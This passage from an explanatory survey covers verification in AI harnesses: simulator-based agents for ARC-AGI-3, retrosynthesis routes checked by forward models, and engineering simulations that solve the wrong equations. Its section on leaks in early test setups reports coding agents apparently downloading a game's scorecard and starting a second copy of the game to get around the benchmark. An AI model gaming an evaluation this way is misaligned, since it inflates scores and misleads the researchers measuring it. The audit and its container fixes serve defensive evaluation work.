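| Press of "right" | Predicted frame | Actual frame |
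|---|---|---|
| First (replayed) | 0 2 0 5 0 0 9 | 0 2 0 5 0 0 9 |
| Second (replayed) | 0 0 2 5 0 0 9 | 0 0 2 5 0 0 9 |
| Third (new) | 0 0 0 2 0 0 9 | 0 0 2 5 0 0 9 |

The 2 did not move on the third press. If the harness stops here, it avoids the three remaining presses, and the old model will now fail replay. At least two corrected models fit all three presses. The 5 may block the 2, or the 2 may be able to move only twice. Pressing "left" would distinguish these two models, because the 2 would move back under the first rule and stay put under the second. No such test was available in the grid puzzles, but here it takes only one action.

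The guess about the goal has even less support. It fits the record only because the 2 has never reached the 9. If the 2 reached the 9 and the level continued, replay would show that the guess is wrong. But no recorded move can confirm a goal until the agent has won a level.

### Rodionov's system

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a harness that follows this procedure in the real games. Its proposer is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can read, edit and run files in a working directory. A scripted controller, which contains no game-specific information, starts the game, passes on the observations, resets a level after a loss and sends prewritten prompts.

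The working directory starts with empty templates for the parts of a simulator, which the agent has to fill in:

- The **transition engine** takes a state and an action and returns the next state, along with whether the level is still running, won or lost.
- The **state reconstruction** turns the first frame of a level into the engine's starting state.
- The **renderer** turns a state back into a grid of 64 by 64 cells.
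- The **planner** searches for a sequence of actions that wins the level inside the model.

The renderer makes strict checking possible because it lets a program compare all 4,096 cells of the predicted screen with the actual one. Without it, a model could predict that "the block moves left", and someone would have to judge whether that matches the screen.

The agent should run two verifiers after every change to its simulator. One replays the recorded attempts and checks that the simulator reproduces them exactly. The other runs the planner on every level the agent has completed and checks that its plan still wins in the simulator. Together they catch changes that make the simulator correct for level 4 but wrong for level 1.

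A third program, the plan executor, runs a proposed plan in the model and the real game at the same time. After each action, it compares the predicted frame with the actual one. It stops at the first difference and saves the evidence. A plan validator also reports the first action that goes wrong, but it does so before any action is taken, whereas the executor must take a real action to find each error. The prompt instructs the agent to use the executor as early as possible and to fix any mismatch before continuing, but the agent can bypass the executor by sending actions directly to the game.

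The controller also repeatedly prompts the agent to simplify its model by replacing special cases with shared rules. Simplicity probably matters more here than in Imbue's search, because each model has to work for several levels.

On the 25 public games, with one run per game, this system scored 58.12% with GPT-5.5 and completed 15 games. With GPT-5.4, it scored 41.29% and completed eight. Results varied widely between games, and GPT-5.4 sometimes did much better than GPT-5.5, scoring 49.8% against 9.1% in one game. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits too early to a wrong model of the game and keeps refining it instead of considering others.

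### What a passing replay shows

The games are deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always lead to the same frames. Any mismatch in a replay therefore means that something in the program is wrong. In a noisy environment, exact matching would also reject correct models, so a harness would need a looser comparison.

A passing replay is much weaker evidence, because it only shows that the model fits the situations the agent has already been in. In the small game, the first model passed although it was wrong about what happens at the 5. Comparing 4,096 cells doesn't help much, since most never change. A long record of the same few moves also tests only the same few rules. The frame may also leave out part of the state, such as a count of moves, and a wrong guess about that part will pass until it affects something visible.

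As with the grid puzzles, a program could pass by storing the record. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), a follow-up study from July, forbids this in its prompts. The engine and the renderer may not load any recorded observations. The agent may patch a visual detail that it can't explain, but the verifier then prints a warning, and the prompt describes every patch as a sign that the model is missing something.

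Predicting a new frame is a harder test than reproducing an old one, because an agent can edit its model until it fits the recorded frames but can't adjust a prediction to an outcome it hasn't seen. This is the main advantage of the plan executor over replay.

Completing a level doesn't prove that the model is right either. Random play wins the first level of one public game once in 355 tries. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays from two language models that scored below 0.5% on the semi-private games. According to Rodionov's summary, some agents completed an early level without learning a rule that carried over to later ones. Others noticed what an action did but inferred the wrong general rule, or mistook the game for a familiar one.

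### Leaks in the early test setups

Coding agents can also look for ways to bypass the game. Rodionov audited runs from earlier versions of the test setup, which already isolated the agent in a container and kept the game's name out of the prompt. But the server still exposed the name, and the agent could also list the running processes and read the name in the command that started the controller. The container also had internet access, and Codex could search the web.

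In one run, GPT-5.5 appears to have downloaded a scorecard or related material for a game called dc22. In an older run, GPT-5.4 appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without affecting its score. In several other runs, the agent tried to search the web but apparently found nothing useful.

A second copy of the game is a perfect simulator. An agent that has one doesn't need to infer any rules, so its score no longer measures what the benchmark is meant to test. As with other ways of gaming a check, using the copy raises the score without breaking anything the scoring program can detect.

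Rodionov then removed the game's name and every mention of ARC from everything the agent could read. The container can now reach only OpenAI's services, web search is off, and the server won't start a second copy. Rodionov excluded all results from the old setups. These measures don't rule out every attack. An agent could in principle edit its own configuration to turn web search back on, but the audit found no case of this.

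The leaks could also have distorted comparisons between harnesses, because simpler agents, which had fewer instructions about how to work, were more likely to use the leaks. Simple agents seemed to do about as well as the full system in early experiments, but those experiments ran on the leaky setups, so part of the simple agents' scores may have come from the leaks.

### Which parts of the harness help

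The July study repeated the comparison on the repaired setup. Rodionov names two forerunners from 2024 that also used programs to model an environment. WorldCoder builds a Python model from interaction, revises it when it conflicts with the record, and plans with it. Code World Models combines a language model with tree search to write and repair such programs. Rodionov asked whether an agent that can already write code does better when the harness requires it to maintain a simulator.

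The study compared four variants, each of which adds something to the one before:

1. **Text only.** The agent keeps a written description of how the game works.
2. **Executable model.** It must also maintain a simulator and a planner, in any form it likes.
3. **Simplification.** The controller also sends prompts to simplify the model whenever the agent hands back control, typically after a level.
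4. **Verification.** The agent also receives the fixed templates and the verifier programs, and its model must reproduce every recorded frame exactly.

All four variants can run Python, so even the text-only agent can write a short script. Rodionov ran each variant with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at OpenAI's high and xhigh reasoning effort settings. Each of the 16 combinations played each of the 25 public games once. The table gives the scores, with the number of unfinished levels (out of 183) in parentheses.

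| Model and effort | Text only | Executable model | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 (85) | 33.54 (92) | 30.60 (88) | 39.16 (78) |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 (71) | 44.72 (73) | 53.10 (59) | 53.72 (45) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 (36) | 51.16 (53) | 58.35 (34) | 65.64 (22) |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 (17) | 69.70 (17) | 73.09 (14) | 74.78 (12) |

The full treatment ranks first in every row. If all four variants were equally good, any given one would do this by chance once in 256 times, so the treatment probably helps. It leads the text-only variant by an average of 6.8 points.

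The individual gaps are much less certain. With GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort, verification scored higher than the text-only setup in ten games, lower in ten and the same in five. Results vary so much between games that the standard error of the 2.27-point gap is about 7.5 points. The 13-point gap in the second row is about twice its standard error.

Requiring an executable model without checking it didn't help on average. It lowered the score in three of the four settings, by up to 7.7 points. Rodionov attributes this to maintaining the simulator, which takes effort away from solving the game. An unchecked simulator can also mislead the planner. Simplification then raised the score in three settings and lowered it in the weakest one, GPT-5.4 at high effort. Perhaps rewriting a model that isn't yet stable only damages it.

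The model often mattered more than the variant. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 at the same effort raised the text-only score by 25 to 32 points, several times the average effect of the full treatment.

The variants also differ greatly in cost. Rodionov measured cost in "cost tokens", which weight input and output tokens by their prices, with one output token as the unit. The table gives the totals for all 25 games, rounded to the nearest million.

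| Model and effort | Text only | Executable model | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 81 | 66 | 127 | 148 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 98 | 104 | 177 | 204 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 63 | 54 | 138 | 205 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 68 | 74 | 163 | 222 |

Verification used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many cost tokens as text only. Raising the reasoning effort took far fewer cost tokens per point gained. With GPT-5.5, raising the text-only agent's effort from high to xhigh added 13.7 points and used 5 million more cost tokens. Switching to verification while keeping the effort at high added 6.8 points and used 142 million more. The difference was similar but less extreme with GPT-5.4. On a limited token budget, it makes sense to raise the effort first and add verification afterwards.

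The study cannot show why the full treatment helped, because the last variant adds the templates, the helper programs and the exact-match requirement all at once. The gain over simplification could come from any of them. GPT-5.4 at high effort gained 8.6 points at this step, and it may have benefited just from not having to design its own interfaces. No variant had verification without simplification. The text-only agent also never received a matching amount of extra computation, for example through prompts to review its written description as often as the other agents revised their code.

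The study also provides little evidence about the plan executor, because none of the prompts mentioned the program, though it was still in the verification agent's workspace. Any measured benefit of checking therefore comes mainly from replaying what has already happened. Nobody has isolated the effect of stopping at the first wrong prediction.

### Getting stuck on a wrong idea

Replay did not prevent the failure that Rodionov had suspected in May. In one game, the verification agent with GPT-5.5 scored 4.76 at xhigh effort, completing only the first of six levels. The same agent scored 85.93 in that game at high effort. This one failure lowered the average for the 25 games by about three points, which is more than the gap between the verification and text-only agents at xhigh effort.

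In another run, which Rodionov had to discard after a later machine failure, the verification agent spent 1,008 actions on a first level with a human baseline of 61. Taking that many actions earns a score of about 0.4% on the level. An agent can be right about how everything moves and still misunderstand the goal, and replay won't reveal this unless the agent reaches the state it takes for a win.

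Rodionov's remedy was a prompt that the controller sends after a loss if the agent has spent more than 50 further actions on the level. The agent must then consider what it may have overlooked, and propose a new hypothesis and a different plan. With this prompt and a faster game client, the score for GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort rose from 74.78 to 82.01. This was one run of the benchmark, and Rodionov didn't test the two changes separately.

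### The same comparison with a stronger model

Rodionov later ran the two outermost variants with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, at its xhigh and maximum effort settings. Both variants included the new prompt.

| Effort and variant | Score | Unfinished levels | Actions | Cost tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xhigh, text only | 92.34 | 5 | – | 32.32 |
| xhigh, verification | 98.97 | 0 | 8,347 | 90.75 |
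| Maximum, text only | 95.97 | 0 | 10,111 | 30.60 |
| Maximum, verification | 98.77 | 0 | 7,758 | 103.49 |

At maximum effort, the text-only agent also completed every level, with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline of 17,135. The verification agent used 23% fewer actions than the text-only agent, but more than three times as many cost tokens. About half of the points the text-only agent lost were in one game, where it finished every level but took too many actions. Requiring a simulator is therefore no longer necessary for a model this strong to finish the public games, though it may still save actions.

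GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the public games, so its training data may have included them. Memorized solutions can't fully explain its high score with the harness, though, because they should also have helped without one. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, cite a score of only 13.33% for the same model on the same games without such a harness.

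Most of the rise from 13% to 96% can't come from a required simulator either, because the text-only agent doesn't have one. It has files, Python and a conversation that continues throughout the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) suggests that memory accounts for much of the rise. One setting kept the model's reasoning from earlier turns, and the other allowed compaction, which condenses a long conversation so it can continue. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup.

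Other harnesses with executable models have also scored well on the public games, though their results vary widely. ARC Prize lists self-reported scores of 100% for Tycho and 99.9% for Retrodict, which requires a hypothesis to reproduce the recorded history before the agent takes more actions. OPINE-World, in which one agent acts while another rewrites the model and looks for errors in it, scored 78.4%. DreamTeam, with six specialized agents, scored 38.1% at a cost of $18,000. These systems used different models at different times, so their scores don't show which design is best.

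Zeng and colleagues report 98.98% for a similar harness with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Their harness reran every game that scored below 80 with another model or a higher effort setting and kept the better score, which biases both figures upward. Even so, 95.35% is slightly below the score of Rodionov's text-only agent, which also used GPT-5.6 Sol but ran each game only once.

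### Results on the held-out games

The semi-private games are a better test because neither the models nor the harness designers have seen them. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% on them. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of up to 99.9% for the next model.

ARC Prize now tests each model in two harnesses, neither of which requires a simulator. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compacts long conversations, much like OpenAI's two settings. Faisal (2026) reports the December scores in *ARC Prize 2026*. These are presumably also for semi-private games, because ARC Prize's official leaderboard excludes public ones.

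| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $26,000 in the Standard harness and about $19,000 in the Provider Adapter, so preserving the reasoning was both cheaper and more accurate. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it could solve.

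Astra's notes resemble a text-only world model. They record objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand that Astra made up for each game. One note, for example, records the turn number, the player's position and direction, and that the player is carrying nothing. When ARC Prize ran Astra in another harness where it could execute code, Astra wrote game models, search programs and planners. In a maze game with guards, it also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what it observed. Astra thus built much of what Rodionov's harness had supplied as templates, just as newer models took over the propose-and-check loop for grid puzzles.

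Entries to the ARC-AGI-3 competition must run offline on the fully private games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal. ARC Prize had already given the company a mid-year prize for an entry in which a small open model plays by writing and running Python. In the winning paper, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, the model gets a complete history of what it has seen and done and can search it with code.

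Rodionov had no access to the private games, so it is unclear whether the verification agent would keep its lead on them. A harness that works on some games can fail completely on others. *ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of harnesses that researchers built while looking at only three public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a fourth game, but on a fifth game the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

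## Planning chemical syntheses backwards and checking them forwards

An agent in the ARC-AGI-3 games can test its simulator by making a move, but a chemist has to carry out a planned synthesis in a laboratory to test it. Laboratory work is slow and expensive, so planning programs check the reactions first. VAL can check classical plans exactly, but chemistry has no equivalent, and the usual substitute is a neural network trained on records of past reactions.

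### Splitting a molecule until every part is for sale

Retrosynthesis means planning a synthesis backwards from the molecule that someone wants to make (the target). The planner splits the target into simpler molecules, called precursors, that a single reaction could turn into it. It then splits each precursor in the same way, and stops when suppliers sell every molecule that is left. The painkiller paracetamol gives a small tree (leaving out solvents and catalysts):

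```
paracetamol
    option 1: attach an acetyl group
        acetic anhydride                  (for sale)
        4-aminophenol
            option 1: reduce a nitro group
                hydrogen                  (for sale)
                4-nitrophenol
                    option 1: nitrate phenol
                        phenol            (for sale)
                        nitric acid       (for sale)
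    option 2: rearrange an oxime
        4-hydroxyacetophenone oxime
            option 1: form the oxime
                4-hydroxyacetophenone     (for sale)
                hydroxylamine             (for sale)
```

This is an AND-OR tree. Each molecule is an OR node because one working reaction is enough to make it, and each reaction is an AND node because it needs all of its precursors. A molecule counts as solved if it is for sale, or if at least one reaction makes it from precursors that are all solved. If acetic anhydride were unavailable, option 1 for paracetamol would fail even if 4-aminophenol were easy to get, and only the oxime option would remain.

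The result also depends on which chemicals the planner treats as for sale. Suppliers do sell 4-aminophenol, so a planner with an ordinary catalog could stop after one reaction. Morgunov and Batista (2025) found in *Procrustean Bed for AI-Driven Retrosynthesis* that the catalogs used for different planners' published scores vary in size more than a thousandfold.

Such a tree is also a classical planning problem in which each reaction is an action. In *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models translate known routes into PDDL. When the models wrote the files directly from the molecules' structures, a classical planner solved none of the problems. When the models first matched molecules to labels, then listed each reaction's inputs and outputs, and then wrote the files, the planner solved every problem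 that GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 had translated. But the planner assumes that every reaction in the file works, which is the main thing in doubt for newly proposed reactions.

### Predicting what a proposed step would make

A forward model predicts the product of a reaction from its starting molecules. To check a proposed step, the harness gives the step's starting molecules to the forward model and compares the predicted product with the molecule the step should make. Round-trip accuracy is the share of target molecules for which the two match.

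In the paracetamol tree, an acetyl group could attach to 4-aminophenol at its nitrogen or its oxygen. The nitrogen reacts more readily, so a good forward model predicts paracetamol and the step passes. Nitrating phenol is harder to check because it gives a mixture of 4-nitrophenol and 2-nitrophenol. If the forward model predicts only 2-nitrophenol, the check would reject a step that does produce the right molecule. Accepting a match anywhere among the forward model's ten best predictions would avoid this error but also make the test easier to pass.

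In *RETRODFM-R*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model of the same name to propose single steps. They tested it on USPTO-50K, a set of about 50,000 reactions from US patents. Its first proposal matched the recorded precursors for 66.1% of the test molecules and passed the round-trip check for 87.7%, so for at least a fifth of the molecules it passed despite differing from the record.

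Many of these proposals are probably valid, since chemists can make most molecules in several ways. Chemists blindly compared RetroDFM-R's proposals with the recorded reactions in 100 cases where the two differed, and 66% of their judgments rated the proposal as better or equally good. Most of the differences were small, such as bromine in place of chlorine. But LocalRetro, an older method that applies reaction templates, matched the record for only 53.4% of molecules, while its proposals passed the check for 89.5%. A forward model may score reactions partly on how conventional they look.

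When RetroDFM-R makes ten proposals per molecule, the forward model accepts at least one for 99.2% of molecules, so the score leaves little room to separate good proposers from better ones. *Order Matters in Retrosynthesis* (2026) calls this kind of score round-trip coverage. It differs from true coverage because it includes wrong proposals that the forward model accepts.

Round-trip scores from different studies may not be comparable. *Single-step Retrosynthesis via Reinforcement Learning from Forward Feedback* (2026) notes that they depend on how a study combines proposals, runs the forward model and treats invalid outputs. *DiffER$^2$* (2026) reports a first-try round-trip accuracy of 53.8% for a model called R-SMILES. That is lower than the 56.3% rate of exact matches with the record that Zhang and colleagues report for the same model. Missing reagents (the other chemicals a reaction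 needs) may partly explain the gap. The forward model in *DiffER$^2$* is 91% accurate on USPTO-50K, but retrosynthesis models usually don't propose reagents, so the forward model has to infer them.

### Four claims about a route

A planner's score can support any of four claims, and they differ greatly in strength:

| Claim | Test | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The route is closed | Every starting material is in a catalog | Any reaction in it may be impossible |
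| A forward model supports it | The model predicts the right product at every step | The model may be wrong, and the route may lack workable conditions |
| Judges rate it well | Chemists or language models read it | They may miss a problem that appears only in practice |
| It works | A laboratory makes the target | It may still be too costly or hard to scale up |

*Verification-Guided Retrosynthesis* (Shi and Zhuo, 2026) measured the gap between the first two claims on a standard set of 190 targets. Its planner used a neural network to propose reactions and an ordinary search to combine them. The planner closed routes for 172 targets, but a forward model accepted every step of the first closed route for only 58 of these.

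Some closed routes contain reactions that no chemist would attempt. Morgunov and Batista describe one with a step that combines seven molecules at once. The planner had reproduced the step exactly from a faulty record, which also appears in the benchmark's reference route. In other closed routes from the same planner, the product contained groups of atoms that none of the precursors could supply. A program can catch the missing atoms by counting. The seven-molecule step is harder for a learned forward model to catch, because a model trained on the same patents may have learned the same mistake.

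### How often the forward model is wrong

In *Trustworthy Retrosynthesis* (2025), Sadowski, Radusinović and colleagues noted that nobody had exhaustive data on how many reactions that pass a round-trip check are plausible. Shi and Zhuo have since tested ReactionT5, the forward model in their main experiments, on 1,000 reactions that experts had labeled. It accepted 147 of the 500 bad reactions (29%) and rejected 82 of the 500 good ones (16%).

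Whether the check is good enough depends on how often the proposer's suggestions are good. If 90% of proposed reactions are good, about 96% of accepted ones are. All five steps in a route of accepted reactions are then good 83% of the time, compared with 59% without the check. If only half of the proposed reactions are good, 74% of accepted ones are, and all five steps are good only 22% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent, which is optimistic if one misunderstood type of reaction recurs in a route.

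The false-accept rate can also rise when a system optimizes its proposals to pass the round-trip check. *RETRO SYNFLOW* (2025) describes a proposer that can steer its output this way. The forward model misclassified 25% of the chemically valid precursors without steering and 14% with it. But in some cases the steered version proposed infeasible precursors where the unsteered version had found the correct ones.

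### Using the verdicts to direct the search

A planner can do more with the forward model than filter finished routes. Shi and Zhuo compared several ways of using its verdicts on the 190 targets, with at most 500 calls to the proposer per target:

| Use of the forward model | Targets with a fully accepted route |
|---|---|
| Check the first closed route only | 58 |
| Keep searching and check each closed route | 97 |
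| Also remove rejected reactions from the search | 113 |
| Also favor accepted reactions | 119 |

All four methods closed routes for the same 172 targets. Continuing to search produced the largest gain, as simply re-asking GPT-4 did in the planning experiments, but feeding the verdicts back added 22 more targets.

The planner can discard a rejected reaction at once, because the rejection rules out every route that contains it, but an accepted reaction may still need precursors that the planner has no way to make. In a separate comparison, the planner found accepted routes for 126 targets when it used only rejections. Favoring accepted reactions immediately lowered this to 116, because the search put too much effort into branches that it could not finish. Waiting to favor them until they had appeared in a closed route raised the number to 135. A harness should therefore wait for some sign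 that the rest of the problem is solvable before it puts much more search into a step that passed a local check.

All of these numbers count routes accepted by the same forward model that directed the search. For a more independent test, Shi and Zhuo took 251 targets for which a search directed by a different forward model had found an accepted route. A version of ReactionT5 not used in the search accepted 181 of these routes, compared with 117 of the first closed routes for the same targets, so the search had evidently improved the chemistry as measured by a second model too. But ReactionT5 rejected the other 70 routes, and at least one of the two models must be wrong about each of them.

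### How Rachel builds a route

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rachel*, describe an environment in which a general-purpose language model, GPT-5.5, makes all the decisions about a route. Rachel executes and checks the chemistry but has no search algorithm or stopping rule of its own. The process works as follows:

1. GPT-5.5 sees the current molecule, the overall plan and the operations available. It picks a predefined operation or writes its own set of precursors.
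2. Rachel tries the step in a sandbox. Fixed rules check whether every atom has a source, whether the molecule changed only where it should, and whether its functional groups (the reactive parts) are compatible with the reaction.
3. If the rules raise a warning, GPT-5.5 reviews the step and may still accept it. A hard block prevents it from accepting the step.
4. An accepted step becomes part of the stored route, and its precursors join a queue.
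5. GPT-5.5 decides which molecules to split further and which to treat as starting materials. It can revise the plan at any time.

GPT-5.5's initial plan for one target kept a complicated ring system intact but didn't include a way to make it. After working back to a simpler ester, the model revised the plan to build the ring from two smaller molecules, and the final route included that reaction. The model revised its plan for 35 of 120 benchmark targets and 23 of 25 difficult ones.

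The checks leave much to the model's judgment. In one case, GPT-5.5 had two versions of a step that adds bromine to a molecule, only one of which named a source of bromine. Rachel gave both the status "missing evidence", and GPT-5.5 chose the version with the source. For the difficult targets, GPT-5.5 selected 247 proposals with this status, and 246 of them ended up in final routes. Li and colleagues call the checks a "demonstration-level" verifier that doesn't establish whether a reaction would work. The planning doesn't use a forward model.

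### What Rachel's results measure

The main score is strict closure. A route is strictly closed if it is complete and every starting material has an identifier and a supplier's record in PubChem, a public chemical database. Certain metal reagents that chemists prepare on the spot also qualify if their sources are available. The researchers applied this test after planning ended, so GPT-5.5 could not use the results.

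The table compares Rachel with GPT-5.5 alone and two other systems that use language models. AOT\* searches an AND-OR tree, and SyntheLite has a language model outline a route that a template-based search then fills in. The 120 benchmark targets come from PaRoutes, a collection of routes from patents. The 25 difficult targets come mostly from studies published after GPT-5.5's knowledge cutoff. For these difficult targets, the last column gives the share of steps in each system's closed routes where two forward models both ranked the intended product among their top ten predictions.

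| System | Closed, benchmark (of 120) | Closed, difficult (of 25) | Steps supported, difficult targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rachel | 111 | 24 | 67 of 308 (21.8%) |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 95 | 15 | 19 of 104 (18.3%) |
| AOT\* | 95 | 14 | 10 of 65 (15.4%) |
| SyntheLite | 83 | 6 | 9 of 33 (27.3%) |

Rachel closes far more of the difficult targets, but the forward models support only about a fifth of the steps. Either much of the chemistry is wrong, or the forward models are unreliable for molecules like these. They had no information about reagents or conditions. Some of the targets are also very large, and one of the two models truncates its input at 150 tokens. The score doesn't show which explanation is right, so the 24 closed routes remain largely unchecked.

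The evidence is better for the 58 benchmark targets that all four systems closed. For these, both forward models supported 57.4% of the steps in Rachel's routes and 71.7% of those in the patent routes. The patent steps are reported reactions, so the forward models probably reject many steps that work, although some patent records are faulty. Rachel's routes are also longer, averaging six steps compared with 3.4 for the patent routes. If support for each step were independent of the others, about one in 28 of Rachel's routes would have support at every step, compared with about one in three of the patent routes.

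GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also rated the routes for these 58 targets without being told which system had produced them. Both gave Rachel the highest average overall score, though Opus 5 scored GPT-5.5 alone almost as high. Both rated Rachel's routes slightly lower than those of GPT-5.5 alone on whether side reactions would be manageable. The two raters may make the same mistakes about chemistry as GPT-5.5, and no human experts assessed the routes for the difficult targets.

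### Which parts of Rachel matter

Li and colleagues also replaced GPT-5.5's decisions with three fixed policies. One chose the step that simplified the molecule most, another chose the step with the highest built-in score, and the third chose at random among steps that passed the checks. These policies found complete routes for only 6 to 15 of the 120 benchmark targets, although 70% of the steps they tried passed Rachel's checks. Passing a local check is evidently weak evidence that a step leads to a complete route.

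This comparison probably exaggerates the value of GPT-5.5's choices among steps. The fixed policies appear to have used only predefined operations, whereas GPT-5.5 could also invent precursors. Without that ability, GPT-5.5 closed only 2 of 25 difficult targets. Much of the gap may therefore come from having better proposals to choose from.

Other restrictions had smaller effects. GPT-5.5 closed 17 of the 25 difficult targets without a stored plan, 16 without sketches of the next steps, and 18 without detailed explanations of what the checks had found. In that last condition, the model was still told whether a step could proceed, so the loss of six targets compared with the unrestricted runs suggests that specific feedback helps, as naming the first error did in Blocksworld. Each condition had only one run per target. No condition switched the checks off, so the study doesn't show how many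 closed routes depend on the checks or how many bad reactions the checks prevent.

### Two other ways to use a language model

*DeepRetro* (Sathyanarayana, Hiremath and colleagues, 2025) first runs a conventional template-based search on the target molecule and calls the language model only if that search finds no route. The model then proposes single steps, and the harness checks that each precursor has valid bonds, looks stable and makes sense as part of the reaction. DeepRetro repeats the whole procedure on each precursor that passes. This is close to the recursive loop in general-purpose harnesses, except that a specialist program tries each molecule before the language model does.

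With Claude 4 Opus, DeepRetro closed 183 of the 190 targets that Shi and Zhuo used, while the best conventional system in the comparison closed 177. The paper doesn't give a score for DeepRetro's template search without the language model, so it is unclear how many of the 183 needed the model.

DeepRetro needed human help with harder molecules. In five case studies, mostly of complex natural products, chemists corrected structures, suggested intermediates or divided the target into fragments. Each case took between 6 and 14 runs. DeepRetro found a route to the antibiotic erythromycin B only after one key human suggestion. Sathyanarayana and colleagues consider two of the five routes new to the literature. They also say that their checks miss many edge cases and that an early mistake can spread through later steps, since every further split starts from the wrong molecule.

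AOT\* (Song, Pan and colleagues, 2025) has the language model write a complete route each time instead of a single step. It discards routes that fail a check against known reaction templates and adds the others to an AND-OR tree. It then selects an unsolved molecule from a promising part of the tree and asks the model for a complete route to it. Each molecule has only one node, so a solution found in one branch is available in all of them.

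On 100 hard targets, AOT\* with DeepSeek-V3 found complete routes for 86% within 100 rounds. An evolutionary search with the same prompts and retrieved examples found them for 74% in 100 rounds and needed 500 to reach 86%. Language models that proposed single steps inside a standard search found them for at most 5%, even after 500 rounds. DeepRetro does much better with single steps, but a template search handles part of its planning, and it was tested on a different set of targets.

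AOT\* also benefits from counting 231 million compounds as purchasable, while the catalog that Morgunov and Batista recommend for realistic tests has about 300,000. The reward in AOT\* combines the share of precursors that are for sale with a measure of how simple they are. Neither predicts what the reaction would produce, so a high closure rate shows that the search is efficient but not that the chemistry is sound.

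### Chemists and laboratories

Expert review is a stricter test. Sadowski and colleagues had chemists with PhDs label every reaction in a route by the type and severity of its problems, then gave each route the label of its worst reaction. On 32 new drug-like targets, their system RetroTrim was the only one tested whose routes contained no nonsensical reactions. It also found the most routes without any problems.

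RetroTrim requires each reaction to pass three tests. One model estimates how likely the reaction is, another has learned to distinguish real reactions from artificial bad ones, and a database search looks for similar reactions that chemists have carried out. The tests catch different kinds of errors, so together they work better than any one alone. However, the database test rejects any reaction without a known precedent, even one that would work.

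None of the papers on Rachel, DeepRetro, AOT\* and RetroDFM-R reports making a molecule in a laboratory by a newly planned route. The closest evidence is agreement with already published syntheses. Zhang and colleagues tested RetroDFM-R on the cancer drug osimertinib, and its top-ranked proposal matched the published route at all five steps. For the asthma drug salmeterol, the four published steps ranked fourth, fourth, second and first among its proposals. A planner that always took the top proposal would have departed from the published route, though its alternative might also have worked.

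A chemist also needs to know the solvent, temperature and other conditions for each reaction. *Project Ariadne* (2026) points out that a predicted route merely assumes that workable conditions exist. DeepRetro does suggest conditions, and chemists judged 80% of the details that Claude 4 Opus supplied to be accurate. If each step had an 80% chance of having the right conditions, and errors were independent, a ten-step route would have the right conditions at every step only about 11% of the time.

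## Engineering simulations that run but model the wrong physics

Engineers have a better check than chemistry's learned forward models, because a numerical solver can accurately compute heat, stress or fluid flow once it has the equations. But in the harnesses in this section, the language model writes the equations too, as if the proposer in a planning problem also wrote the domain file that VAL uses to check its plan. The solver then solves the problem those equations describe, which may not be the one the user intended.

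### A heat problem with four clean runs

Suppose a concrete wall is one meter thick. Its left face stays at 100 °C, air at 20 °C cools its right face, and a heat source inside it gives off 80 watts per cubic meter. The temperature T at depth x and time t obeys the heat equation

c ∂T/∂t = k ∂²T/∂x² + q,

where c is the heat that warms a cubic meter by one degree, k is the conductivity (here 2 watts per meter per degree) and q is the source. The right face loses 2 watts per square meter for every degree by which it is warmer than the air. Once the temperatures stop changing, the solution is T = 100 − 10x − 20x².

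The table compares this solution with the results of three faulty input files. In a correct steady solution, each square meter of wall gives off 80 watts more than it takes in.

| Input file | Middle | Right face | Heat out minus heat in | Right face follows the air-cooling rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 °C | 70 °C | 80 W | Yes |
| No heat source | 80 °C | 60 °C | 0 W | Yes |
| Right face fixed at 20 °C | 65 °C | 20 °C | 80 W | No |
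| Conductivity 0.2 instead of 2 | 123 °C | 45 °C | 80 W | Yes |

All four files run without errors and give a smooth, believable temperature curve. The heat balance exposes the missing source and the cooling rule exposes the wrong boundary condition, but the wrong conductivity passes both tests.

A file can also leave out the term c ∂T/∂t, which does no harm if the user wants the final temperatures. But if the wall starts at 20 °C and the user asks for the temperature in the middle of the wall after one hour, the faulty file gives 90 °C, while the right answer is still about 20 °C.

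Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, describe all four kinds of error in simulations that converged normally. They also made 30 pairs of correct and faulty input files. Every file ran successfully, so checking only whether the simulation ran would have caught none of the errors.

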